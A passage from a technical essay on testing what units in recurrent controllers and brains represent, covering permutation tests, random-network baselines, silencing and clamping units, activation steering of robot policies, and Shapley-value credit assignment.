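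Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein tried this method on 20,000 simulated neurons whose firing rates followed one of the action values. It identified 42% of them and missed most of the others because spiking is noisy. They then simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates were random walks, starting at 2.5 spikes per second and changing by a small random amount on each trial, and paired these neurons with unrelated sessions. The method again identified 42% as action-value neurons, where chance would give 9.5%.

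Real neurons gave similar results. They were paired with simulated action values from an unrelated task, and 36% of those from a monkey's motor cortex passed the test, as did 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats and 43% from the rat basal ganglia, which include the striatum. Studies of the striatum had typically reported between 10% and 40%.

Doubling the number of blocks did not reduce the false matches. Mixing the reward probabilities at random from trial to trial did not reduce them either when the regression used estimated action values, because those estimates still change slowly.

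Repeating each neuron's regression with the action values from every other session did work, because it shows how large a coefficient drift alone can produce. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein counted a neuron only if the result from its own session was among the most extreme 5%. This session permutation test accepted about 10% of the random-walk neurons, as expected by chance, and still found 29% of the real action-value neurons. In the rat basal ganglia recordings, the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons at the 1% level fell from 32% to 3.6%, where chance would give about 2%.

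### How a policy unit passes for a value unit

Drift is not the only way to misidentify an action-value unit. Rearranging the softmax rule shows why:

log(P₁ / (1 − P₁)) = β (Q₁ − Q₂)

The probability of choosing action 1 rises with Q₁ and falls with Q₂. If the two values are independent and have equal variance, their difference has a correlation of 0.71 with Q₁ and −0.71 with Q₂. A unit that represents only the policy will therefore correlate with both action values.

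With enough data, the regression would give a policy unit two significant coefficients of opposite sign, and we would recognise it. With noisy data, one of them is often not significant, and the method wrongly treats it as zero and labels the unit "action value". Suppose the t-values (each coefficient divided by its standard error) average 1.5 and −1.5, with a standard deviation of 1, and are significant beyond ±2. If their errors are independent, both coefficients are significant in about 10% of policy units and exactly one is in about 43%, so the method labels about four times as many policy units "action value" as "policy".

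Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein demonstrated such false matches with a learner that had no action values. It used REINFORCE to adjust a single number that set its probability of choosing action 1. Researchers who saw only its behaviour could still fit action values to its choices. When simulated policy neurons were regressed on those fitted values, 38% were classified as action-value neurons and only 14% as policy neurons. Adding the learner's choice to the regression only reduced the misclassified share to 36%.

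Many controllers learn in the same way. The actor network of Song and colleagues, for example, has no obvious need for action values, since even its critic doesn't estimate a separate value for each action. We should be suspicious of a unit in such a network that seems to represent an action value.

To separate the two, we need a quantity that is related to the action values but not to the policy. The sum of the action values will do. Its covariance with their difference is Var(Q₁) − Var(Q₂), which is zero if both values vary equally. The four pairs of reward probabilities in the simulated task meet this condition:

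| Context | Action 1 | Action 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A unit that follows the value of action 1 averages 0.7 in the two contexts with the larger sum and 0.3 in the two with the smaller sum. It also averages 0.7 where the difference is positive and 0.3 where it is negative, whereas a policy unit changes only with the difference.

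Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed marking each of four contexts with its own colour and choosing the context at random on every trial. Once the animal has learned the contexts, the researcher regresses activity on the sum and the difference of the true reward probabilities, which don't drift, and requires both coefficients to be significant. In simulations, 32% of action-value neurons, 5% of policy neurons and 0.2% of random-walk neurons passed this test. Passing doesn't establish that a unit represents a single action value, because a unit that follows 0.9Q₁ − 0.4Q₂ would also pass. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein suggest that the spread of coefficients across the population may be more informative than labels for single neurons.

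### The 2021 reply

In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) re-analysed their own recordings from eight regions of the rat brain. The rats had chosen between two sides of a maze, and the chances of reward changed about every 40 trials.

They first measured how often different tests give false positives by simulating neurons unrelated to the task, with about the same trial-to-trial correlation as the recorded neurons. Ordinary regression labelled just over 10% of the simulated neurons as action-value neurons, compared with the 5% expected by chance. This inflation is much smaller than in the 2018 simulations, probably because the recorded spike counts were only weakly correlated from trial to trial (0.19 on average).

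Four stricter tests kept the false positives near 5%. One was session permutation, and another, the pseudosession test, replaced the other sessions with artificial behaviour from a learning model fitted to the same animal. The remaining two used phase randomisation, which splits a neuron's activity into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them back together. The resulting signal drifts as much as the neuron's real activity, but at different times.

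On the real recordings, the pseudosession test and both versions of phase randomisation found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in all eight regions except the dorsolateral striatum. Session permutation found somewhat fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several regions, including the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus.

Shin and colleagues argue that session permutation is too strict for their data. The better side switched at the start of every block, and blocks had similar lengths, so the action values in any two sessions tended to move together or in opposite directions. A neuron whose activity tracks the values in its own session will therefore also track those from other sessions. They consider phase randomisation more accurate for experiments of this kind.

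Harris reached the opposite conclusion about phase randomisation. In his simulations it gave many false positives, partly because it forces a signal to end near where it started. The two results are compatible, because the neurons Shin and colleagues simulated fluctuated around a fixed level, while Harris's had lasting shifts in firing rate. We can't tell which simulation is more realistic by matching the correlation between neighbouring trials, because the drift that matters here happens over tens of trials. The session permutation results are therefore the safest to rely on, because a test that is too strict misses real neurons but doesn't create false ones. These results make it likely that several brain regions contain neurons related to value, though how many is uncertain.

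It is harder to say what those neurons represent. Depending on the region, between 26% and 63% of the action-value neurons in rats also tracked the sum of the two values, and between 13% and 43% tracked the difference. At most 23% tracked an action value but neither the sum nor the difference. Shin and colleagues interpret this as mixed selectivity. However, the rat analysis relied on estimated values in a task with blocks, the combination that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein warn against.

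Recordings from three monkeys avoid that problem because the values varied randomly from trial to trial. The recordings also showed a mixture of signals, but the paper gives two different periods for them, the second before the options appeared and the cue period. The result makes sense only for the cue period, because a monkey can't know randomly chosen values before it sees the options. The claim that some neurons represent the value of a single action remains much less secure than the claim that many carry some signal related to value.

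### Pairing a unit with the wrong episodes

To run the session permutation test on a controller, we record many episodes from the frozen network and score how well a unit's activity matches the decision variable in the same episode. Then we score the same activity against the decision variable from other episodes. If k of the B mismatched pairings score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1).

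Checking whether a unit correlates better with evidence from its own episode than with evidence from other episodes rules out matches that come from slow drift or elapsed time. A unit that rises at a constant rate in every episode will correlate with the evidence the agent has accumulated, because that tends to grow as well. But it will correlate just as well with the evidence from other episodes, so it fails the test. A unit that follows the stimulus will pass, because the stimulus belongs to the same episode as the choice.

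Controllers avoid two of the difficulties that neuroscientists have with this test. Electrodes often pick up different neurons in each session, and Harris points out that the test can then show only that the population as a whole is related to behaviour. A frozen network has the same units in every session, so we can identify which ones pass. If the task has blocks, we can also randomise their order and length to remove the similarity between sessions that made the test too strict for Shin and colleagues.

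We can test whether a unit follows the stimulus without running more episodes. We draw new stimulus sequences from the program that generated the original and compare the recorded activity with those. This works only when the agent's actions don't affect what it sees next. For tasks where they do, *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) describes exact tests that account for earlier actions.

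*The martingale Z-test* (Harris, 2022) covers the case in which one of the two series comes from a known random rule that can depend on the past. If a controller draws its actions at random, its policy is such a rule. We could therefore use this test to check whether the action an agent has just taken affects a unit's next activity, which would identify units that reflect past actions.

### Untrained networks and shuffled labels

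A unit may be tuned to the decision simply because of how the network is built. For example, if an untrained leaky unit with a self-weight of 0.9 receives 20 independent samples of evidence, its final activity correlates with their total at 0.86. A random recurrent network can contain many such units, and a decoder could combine them into a good estimate of the accumulated evidence.

*The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* demonstrates this in networks without recurrence. The researchers showed image-recognition networks views of a virtual room from 289 locations, each in 24 directions. Some units met the standard criteria for place cells, which are active in particular locations, and the researchers could decode location well above chance even from networks with random weights. In trained networks, removing the most place-like units impaired decoding no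 more than removing the same number at random. According to eLife's record, the preprint appeared with public reviews but without revision.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing trained networks with random ones in interpretability research generally. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "significant" responses to the people's emotions because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result in BERT, a language network, with randomly set weights. Parts of its activity correlated with whether film reviews were positive or negative, and a decoder could predict this to some extent. The paper also reports that the comparison with random networks removed some decoding results and substantially weakened others. That evidence comes from a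 language network, but the comparison is just as easy with a recurrent controller.

An untrained controller behaves differently from a trained one, so it will receive different observations if we let it act. It is better to replay the trained agent's observations to the untrained network and compare that network's activity with the trained agent's choices. Any tuning that is just as strong in the untrained network can't be the result of training. The trained agent may still use it, since training can adjust the output weights to use a signal that was already present.

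*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the activity, which replaces the original units with the same number of random mixtures of them without losing any information that a linear decoder could use. If the mixtures are as selective as the original units, the decision signal is spread across the population, and there is little reason to single out particular units.

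Given 100 trials and 128 units, a linear decoder can usually fit any sequence of left and right choices perfectly, even a random one. We can measure this by shuffling the choices between trials and fitting the decoder again. If it still predicts the shuffled choices on held-out trials, something is wrong with the procedure. But shuffling single trials also destroys any slow changes in behaviour, so if the agent's memory carries over from trial to trial, we should exchange whole episodes instead.

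### Held-out trials and the number of units tested

Testing a decoder on trials it wasn't fitted to rules out overfitting, but not drift. When Harris held out random time points from his unrelated signals, the decoder appeared to work in 100% of simulations. Holding out continuous stretches reduced this to 54% for a behaviour that switched between two states and 92% for one that varied continuously. Fitting the decoder to earlier trials and testing it only on later ones reduced the figures to 1% and 61%. For a controller, the simple answer is to hold out whole episodes that start with an empty memory and use newly drawn stimuli.

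Held-out trials also matter when we select units. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues) warns that using the same data to select something and then to analyse it distorts the result. Imagine 128 units that have nothing to do with the choice, recorded on 50 leftward and 50 rightward trials. The area under the ROC curve for each will be about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.06. The largest of the 128 areas will be around 0.65 by chance, and that unit's area will fall back to about 0.5 on new trials.

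We also need to correct for the number of units tested. Testing 128 unrelated units at the 5% level gives about six false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each unit needs a p-value below 0.0004. With the permutation test above, that takes at least 2,559 mismatched pairings, which is practical for a small controller but rarely possible with animals. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the units we select. Neither correction fixes p-values that are wrong because of drift.

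### Trials that separate the choice from everything else

All these controls can still leave a unit that follows the stimulus, or anything else that usually goes along with the choice. In principle, a regression that includes both stimulus and choice separates them, but only to the extent that they sometimes disagree. If an agent answers correctly on 93% of trials, the two have a correlation of 0.86, and we need nearly four times as many trials to estimate the effect of the choice as precisely as if they were unrelated. At 99% correct, we need about 25 times as many. It is more efficient to design trials that break the link:

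| What the unit may follow instead | Trials that separate it from the choice |
|---|---|
| Stimulus | Errors and correct answers for the same stimulus strength and direction |
| Movement | A late cue that tells the agent which movement stands for which answer |
| Expected reward | Larger or smaller rewards for both options together |
| Position | The same decision from different starting places |
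| Elapsed time | Random delays before the stimulus and random stimulus lengths |

In a foraging task, for example, moving the food zone can show whether a unit's activity tracks the food or the place. Training should also include such trials. If the same movement has always accompanied the same decision, training has not required the network to represent the two separately, and its activity on the first trial that separates them may be poor evidence of how it normally decides.

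Some controllers receive their own previous action as an input, which makes it hard to tell whether a unit is preparing the next action or repeating the last one. We can distinguish the two by replaying the observations from a recorded episode and changing only the previous-action input. If the unit's next activity changes, it depends at least partly on the previous action.

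## Testing a unit by silencing it or clamping it

A unit can pass all of these checks and still have no effect on what the agent does. To find out whether the decision depends on the unit, we have to change its activity and watch the agent's behaviour. In a simulated network, we can overwrite the unit's activity after the network computes it and before it reaches any other unit. This takes only a few lines of code, but choosing the replacement value takes more thought.

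### Choosing the new value

Silencing sets a unit's activity to zero. Mean replacement sets it to the unit's average over many trials. Clamping holds it at a value the experimenter picks. Insertion, also called patching, copies in the value the same unit had on another trial.

Take again the made-up controller for the dot task, and give it both the relay, which is at 0.5 on a typical rightward trial and −0.5 on a typical leftward one, and the constant unit, whose push towards "right" a bias cancels. On a rightward trial, the agent goes right with these probabilities:

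| Intervention | On the relay | On the constant unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 88% |
| Silence | 50% | 12% |
| Replace with the mean | 50% | 88% |
| Insert the value from a leftward trial | 12% | 88% |
| Clamp at 2 | over 99% | over 99% |

Silencing either unit has a large effect, because it also removes a constant offset that the rest of the network relies on. Mean replacement keeps the offset and removes only the variation, so it tests whether the variation matters. Insertion is more specific, because an agent that switches to the other side is responding to what the unit carries, whereas almost any kind of damage could make an agent start guessing. Clamping shows which way a unit pushes the choice, but a large enough value will make almost any connected unit look important.

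Insertion also lets us measure one unit's effect as a fraction of the whole hidden state's effect. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) first measures how far a robot's movement shifts when the full activation from another scene replaces the original, then looks for a small set of features that recovers at least 75% of that shift. In a small controller, if inserting the whole hidden state from a leftward trial lowers the probability of "right" from 88% to 12%, and inserting only one unit's value lowers it to 50%, that unit accounts for half of the effect.

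Clamping a unit to a value it never takes can disrupt the network's behavior for reasons unrelated to the decision. Suppose a unit is always either 0 or 1, with an average of 0.7, and contributes twice its activity to each of two motors. Each motor also receives a steady input of 1. The left motor runs when its total input exceeds 2.5, and the right motor when its total exceeds 2. With the unit at 1, both totals are 3 and both motors run. With the unit at 0, both totals are 1 and neither runs. Replacing the unit's activity with its mean makes both totals 2.4, so only the right motor runs. The agent then circles and its reward collapses, which neither of the unit's real values would have caused.

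Inserting a unit's value from a leftward trial into a rightward one gives the unit a possible value, but can still create an impossible combination because the other units keep their rightward values. A good control is to insert a value from another trial that ended in the same choice. If that also disrupts the agent, the mismatch between units is probably the cause.

### How long to intervene and what to measure

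Varying the timing of an intervention can distinguish units, such as the accumulator and the relay, that have the same effect when the intervention lasts a whole episode. Long interventions produce larger effects, but these are harder to interpret because every unit in the feedback loop receives altered input at every step, and the agent may enter situations it rarely met in training.

With an LSTM unit, it also matters which value we overwrite. Setting the hidden state to zero for one step blocks the unit's output to the rest of the network but leaves the cell state intact, so the unit can largely recover at the next step. Setting the cell state to zero erases the unit's memory.

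In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning-Like Abilities for Robots*, Blynel tested a hidden neuron by setting its value only at the start of each episode. The neuron belonged to a simulated robot with four hidden neurons and two motor neurons, which had to find a reward in one arm of a T-shaped maze and return to it on later trials. Evolution had set the network's weights, which stayed fixed during the trials. The hidden neuron ended the first trial at −1.27 when the reward was on the left and at 2.11 when it was on the right. Blynel then ran 51 fresh episodes, starting this neuron at values from −2.5 to 2.5 and all the others at zero. The robot turned left whenever the starting value was below −0.3 and right whenever it was above −0.1.

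The switch point lies between the two values that the neuron reaches naturally, so the effect doesn't depend on extreme activity. The robot still moved jerkily for a couple of seconds before driving normally, perhaps because the starting values didn't fit together. But it got through the maze every time, so general damage is unlikely to explain the turns.

The same approach works with a whole hidden state. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), agents most often needed about 250 steps to settle on a solution. Starting them with the hidden state from a run that had already settled cut this to about 50 steps. Keeping only the combinations of units that correlated best with behaviour and randomising the rest worked just as well. This is good evidence that the stored state holds what the agent has learned about its situation, but not that any single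 unit does.

Whether to measure the choice or the total reward depends on the question. Suppose an agent chooses correctly on 88% of both leftward and rightward trials, and silencing a unit adds 1 to the score for "right" on every trial. Accuracy rises to 95% on rightward trials and falls to 73% on leftward ones. The average falls by only about four points, so total reward barely changes even though the choices clearly do. Reward can also fall sharply while the decision stays the same, for instance because the agent can no longer move properly. It is best to record both, along with some ability that the unit shouldn't affect.

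### The foraging agents

The best worked example of clamping in a small recurrent controller is still *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents* (Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin, 2001). Its agents were evolved, not trained by reinforcement learning. Each agent's genome listed all the weights of its network. In every generation, 100 agents each lived for 150 steps, and higher scorers were more likely to become parents. The offspring combined their parents' weights, with random changes to 2% of them. Most such runs took 10,000 to 30,000 generations. Because the weights never changed during an agent's life, we can examine the finished network as we would a frozen controller trained by reward.

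According to the paper's 1999 manuscript, the agent lived on a 30-by-30 grid with 250 poison items scattered across it and 30 food items in a 10-by-10 food zone in the south-west corner. Its score was the food it ate minus the poison it ate, divided by 30. It could sense only its own cell and three cells ahead, and it couldn't tell food from poison until it stood on the item. Some agents also received their coordinates, but none received their orientation.

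The networks had 15 to 50 neurons, including five or seven sensors and four neurons that drove the motors. Every neuron except the sensors was either on or off and received input from every neuron in the network.

Successful agents switched between two modes, exploring and grazing. While exploring, they walked in straight lines, turned at walls and ignored items to the side. While grazing, they turned to inspect nearby items and stayed in a small area. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues found a neuron that was active across most of the grid but quiet in and around the food zone, similar to a place cell with its firing reversed.

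They then clamped this neuron on or off for entire episodes. The results for one agent of each type were:

| Agent | Neuron | Steps to reach food zone | Steps to return after leaving | Turned towards items at its side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senses position | Free | 45.4 | 13.5 | 23.0% |
| Senses position | Clamped on | 44.0 | 53.5 | 4.9% |
| Senses position | Clamped off | 105.2 | 12.5 | 37.7% |
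| No position sensor | Free | 55.7 | 24.2 | 22.5% |
| No position sensor | Clamped on | 53.5 | 93.7 | 17.1% |
| No position sensor | Clamped off | 113.8 | 15.2 | 30.1% |

Clamping the neuron on made the agents explore wherever they were, and clamping it off made them graze. General damage can't easily explain this, because it should make the agents worse at everything, while each clamp made them worse at one thing and slightly better at another. With the neuron off, the agents took about twice as long to find the food zone but returned to it sooner after leaving. They could also still tell food from poison, which depended on direct connections from sensors to motors.

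This is why Aharonov-Barki and colleagues called it a command neuron. The switch was much clearer in the agent that sensed its position, which turned towards items at its side 4.9% of the time in one mode and 37.7% in the other. The agent that did not sense its position did so 17.1% and 30.1% of the time, so some of the difference between its modes must lie elsewhere.

In another test, they clamped each interneuron (a neuron that is neither a sensor nor a motor output) of one agent to its average activity. Only clamping the command neuron significantly lowered the score. But the command neuron is always either on or off, so part of the drop could come from holding it at a value it never normally takes. Clamping it on or off gives better evidence because both values are normal for it. The other interneurons together produced the fluctuating input that the command neuron's memory depended on,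 so silencing several of them at once might also have lowered the score.

The clamps gave much the same result in both types of agent, although the command neuron worked differently in each. To see the difference, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues moved the food zone to the middle of the northern wall. In agents that sensed their position, the activity map stayed where it was. The agents kept grazing in the old corner, and their scores fell almost to zero. In agents without a position sensor, the map moved with the food. When there were two food zones, the map showed both.

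The second type of agent had a memory of its last meal. Eating switched the command neuron off, and it came back on after a varying delay, 4.74 steps on average. The neuron was quiet in the food zone only because the agent ate there, and meals came often enough to keep the agent grazing most of the time. Elsewhere, the neuron soon came back on and the agent moved away.

Clamping could not have revealed this, because it overrides whatever normally drives the neuron. It tests how a unit affects the rest of the network, while moving the food tests what the unit responds to. We need both tests to say what the unit contributes to the decision.

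Aharonov-Barki and colleagues checked the memory explanation by replacing the command neuron with a simple rule. The rule switched the neuron off after each meal. At every later step, it switched the neuron back on with probability p if the agent sensed a wall and q if it didn't. The rest of the network ran as usual. With the best settings, p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, the agent scored 0.39, compared with 0.42 for the best evolved agent. This test is harder to pass than a clamp because the rule has to produce the right activity at the right time. The small gap suggests that the rule captured most of what the neuron did.

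The rule does not include the source of the variation in the delay. The network was deterministic, so the variation had to come from its inputs, including chance encounters with poison. When Aharonov-Barki and colleagues removed all the poison, the agents' performance fell by 10%, even though they no longer had anything to avoid. The mechanism was tuned to an environment with poison, and any controller could similarly perform worse when we test it outside the conditions that shaped it.

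When the food zone was in the middle of the grid, agents evolved to search diagonally. They still seemed to switch between modes, but no single command neuron controlled the switch.

### Silencing a brain area with a strong decision signal

The command neuron both followed and controlled the agent's behaviour, but an experiment on monkeys shows that neurons can follow behaviour without controlling it. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) compared two brain areas while two monkeys judged the direction of visual motion and reported it with an eye movement. The middle temporal area (MT) responds to motion. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) ramp up or down as evidence arrives, and many researchers had long thought that they accumulated it.

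Katz and colleagues measured each neuron's choice probability on repeats of exactly the same stimulus. It averaged 0.70 in LIP and only 0.54 in MT. They then silenced each area on one side of the brain by injecting muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural activity:

| Area | Choice probability | Sessions with silencing | Loss of sensitivity to motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT | 0.54 | 6 | 68.5% |
| LIP | 0.70 | 21 | 3.7% (not significant) |

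Silencing LIP didn't bias the monkeys towards either side. The monkeys performed normally when the stimulus was outside the part of the visual field that the silenced MT neurons covered, so the drug hadn't just made them inattentive.

A null result is informative only if the intervention worked as intended. Recordings from electrodes next to the injection site confirmed that the LIP neurons had fallen silent. In a second task, the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets for the same reward, and silencing LIP also made them choose the target on the affected side 8.88% less often. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* groups this result with several others in which silencing parts of the parietal cortex or a connected region biased free choices.

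The LIP result doesn't rule out a modest contribution. Based on the reported test statistic, the 95% confidence interval for the loss of sensitivity extends up to roughly 9%. That is far below the loss in MT, so the effect is clearly larger in MT, though the exact size of the LIP effect is uncertain.

The main challenge came from Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*. They silenced about 1.5 times as much of LIP, in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys, and examined how the effect changed during each session. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often. In most sessions this bias faded over a few hundred trials and had almost disappeared by trial 500, though the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened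 from one session to the next. Jeurissen and colleagues concluded that other parts of the brain had compensated.

Averaging over a whole session would hide much of a bias like this, and the median session in the earlier study, by Katz and colleagues, had 409 trials. But Katz and colleagues had looked for changes within and across sessions and found none. They had also run six sessions with both targets on the affected side, to make it harder for the other hemisphere to take over, and again saw no clear effect. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections spared many of the relevant neurons, and suggest that the conspicuous motion in the earlier study gave the monkeys less reason to accumulate evidence. Katz and colleagues had also tried the classic moving dots, but only in two sessions.

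Another reply concerns where the stimulus appeared. Katz and colleagues put one of the targets, but not the motion, in the part of the visual field that LIP silencing affected. They acknowledged that putting the motion there instead might reveal more. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* cites inactivation experiments by David Freedman's group as evidence that LIP helps to evaluate the stimulus as well as to prepare an eye movement.

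Jeurissen and colleagues make a good case that silencing LIP can affect decisions, but they don't re-establish the older view that LIP accumulates the evidence. Silencing it mostly biased choices towards one side. We would expect losing the accumulator to reduce sensitivity, but the effect on sensitivity was inconsistent between animals. Silencing LIP in one hemisphere also leaves it intact in the other, where it represents the evidence for both options. It remains uncertain whether LIP accumulates evidence or mainly reflects accumulation elsewhere.

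A frozen controller can't compensate for an intervention by changing its weights, which removes one of the difficulties in the monkey experiments, but it can still compensate through its activity. An agent that receives its past actions and rewards as inputs could change its strategy after losses, so we should plot the effect of an intervention trial by trial. Other units may also have carried the same signal before the intervention. *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) examines a small network in which removing any single unit caused no significant loss of accuracy. The two units whose removal did the most harm weren't part of the sequence of activity that made the network interesting.

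### Steering trained agents through chosen units

If a unit controls some part of an agent's behaviour, we should be able to steer the agent through it. Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, did this with simulated cars and legged robots trained by reinforcement learning. Their main driving controller had two hidden layers of 256 units and no recurrence, but the procedure needs only recordings of the units and of the agent's movement:

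1. Run the trained agent for five episodes, recording every unit and movement variables such as speed and rate of turning.
2. Split each recording into short overlapping windows and calculate how strongly each frequency is present in each window.
3. For each movement variable, pick the unit whose pattern of frequencies differs from it least.
4. Overwrite that unit's activity to change the movement.

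To choose the value, Li and colleagues compare the timing of the two signals at the movement's main frequency. If p is the average phase difference, the unit's new activity is

v = c × (1 − |2p|/π)

The part in brackets sets the direction of the push. It is 1 when the unit and the movement rise and fall together, 0 when they are a quarter of a cycle apart, and −1 when they are exactly opposed. The constant c sets the size of the push, and the researchers usually chose it by trying different values and watching the agent.

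The driving agents were trained on quiet roads and tested on busier ones with obstacles. Without help, an agent trained with PPO reached its destination 75% of the time and averaged 3.37 collisions per episode. When people could press keys to activate the chosen units, it succeeded 95% of the time and averaged 0.05 collisions. People intervened on about 2.6 steps per episode, compared with 30.6 when they took over the steering and throttle directly. A four-legged robot that couldn't see obstacles got about two and a half times as far with human help.

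Li and colleagues present the driving results as evidence that the chosen units cause the movements. This seems right in that overwriting the units changes how the car moves. But the improvement in success also depends on people seeing the obstacles and deciding when to press a key, so it doesn't measure how much the units matter when the agent drives alone. Matching by frequency ignores delays, so the overwriting is needed to distinguish a unit that produces a movement signal from one that copies it.

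Choosing c by trial and error brings back the problem of unnatural values. The researchers made a two-legged robot do a backflip by controlling three such units. This control is impressive, but it is weak evidence of what the units normally do, because they had trained the robot only to move forward.

*Latent Activation Editing* (2025) claims the first intervention on the internal activity of a learned robot policy. *Policy Dissection* had intervened on such activity three years earlier, though in simulation. *Latent Activation Editing* also flew real quadrotors and edited the policy's activity to avoid collisions.

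Most recent work uses far larger networks, which take in camera images and written instructions and output robot movements. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) selected groups of 10 or 20 units associated with words such as "fast" or "slow" and held them at a fixed value. In simulation, activating the "fast" units made the robot's hand move 27.73% further on average than activating the "slow" ones. This is a good comparison because both interventions disturb the network in a similar way. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the effects ranged from negligible to very large.

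Holding units at strong fixed values can make a robot fail at tasks it would otherwise complete. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a follow-up by Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), a robot completed 71.37% of its tasks without steering, but as little as 1.8% with strong fixed values. In one example, a robot steered to lift its arm higher hit the top of the microwave it was meant to put a mug in. Success stayed close to normal when a feedback controller adjusted the values at every step according to how far the arm was from the target height. Someone who measured only task success under the fixed values might conclude that the units were essential to the task, when the intervention had pushed the arm too far.

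Babu and colleagues also trained a second policy to set the values, and success rose to 73.88% when it steered height and 76.12% when it steered speed. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) takes a similar approach with a frozen controller for several robots. These systems are useful for control but weaker as tests of what a unit does, because the second policy learns to succeed using whatever units it can set.

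*Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) uses a network closer in scale to a small controller. It trains a simple network to cross a grid by either of two routes, then changes the network's activity to make it prefer one of them. It selects the strength of each intervention on separate validation data and uses a random change to the activity as a baseline. An experimenter clamping a single unit can easily take both precautions by choosing the value on one set of episodes, testing it on another, and applying a change of the same size to randomly chosen units.

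## Dividing responsibility when many units contribute

Silencing one unit at a time shows whether the agent can do without that unit while all the others still work. If two units can do the same job, the agent can do without either one, so both will look unimportant.

Take a made-up controller with three units. A and B can replace each other, and C improves the result as long as A or B is working. The agent's performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, depends on which units are working:

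| Working units | Performance |
|---|---|
| None, or C alone | 0 |
| A alone, or B alone | 0.6 |
| A and B | 0.6 |
| C with A or B | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1 |

Silencing either A or B alone in the full controller does not reduce performance, because the other still works. Silencing C reduces it by 0.4. Someone who tested one unit at a time would conclude that only C matters, although C achieves nothing alone and the agent fails completely when both A and B are silenced. Geneticists have the same problem when they delete single genes. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) points out that deleting a single gene often has little effect.

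### The Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. To apply it to a controller, we silence every unit and then restore them one at a time. Each unit gets credit for the change in performance when we restore it. The credit depends on the order, so we average over all possible orders:

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ over orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

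Here φ(i) is the Shapley value of unit i, n is the number of units, S is the set of units restored before i, and v(S) is the agent's performance when only those units work. Three units have six orders:

| Order of restoring | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
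| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

A and B now rank above C. Silencing a single unit measures only the credit it would get if we restored it last, which is always zero for A and B.

Shapley values have four useful properties. The units' values add up to the difference between the full controller's performance and its performance with every unit silenced. Interchangeable units get equal values. A unit that never changes performance gets zero. If performance is the sum of two measures, a unit's value is the sum of its values for each measure. Shapley proved that no other formula has all four properties. For the foraging agents, whose score was food eaten minus poison eaten, the last property would let us calculate a neuron's contribution to finding food separately from its contribution to avoiding poison.

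Three units have eight combinations to test, but 19 units have 524,288, and 250 units have about 2 × 10⁷⁵. In larger networks, researchers therefore restore the units in randomly chosen orders. Each order gives every unit one credit, and averaging each unit's credits over many orders gives an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value.

In the three-unit controller, the difference between A's and C's credit averages 0.1 across random orders, with a standard deviation of 0.47. With 100 orders, the standard error is 0.047, which is barely small enough to tell A from C. With 1,000 orders, it falls to 0.015. Using 1,000 orders on a controller with 250 units means testing about 250,000 combinations, each over enough episodes to average out the noise in the agent's performance.

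### From functional contribution analysis to Shapley values

Work on evolved controllers arrived at the Shapley value by way of a different method. While the study of the foraging agents was in press, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?*, tried to find contributions that would predict what happens when several neurons are silenced together. Their model was

predicted performance = f(c₁m₁ + c₂m₂ + … + c_N m_N)

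where m is 1 for a working neuron and 0 for a silenced one, c is the neuron's contribution, and f is a curve that never falls as its input rises. The algorithm starts with random contributions. It then alternates between fitting f to the measured performances and adjusting the contributions, until the prediction error stops shrinking. This became functional contribution analysis.

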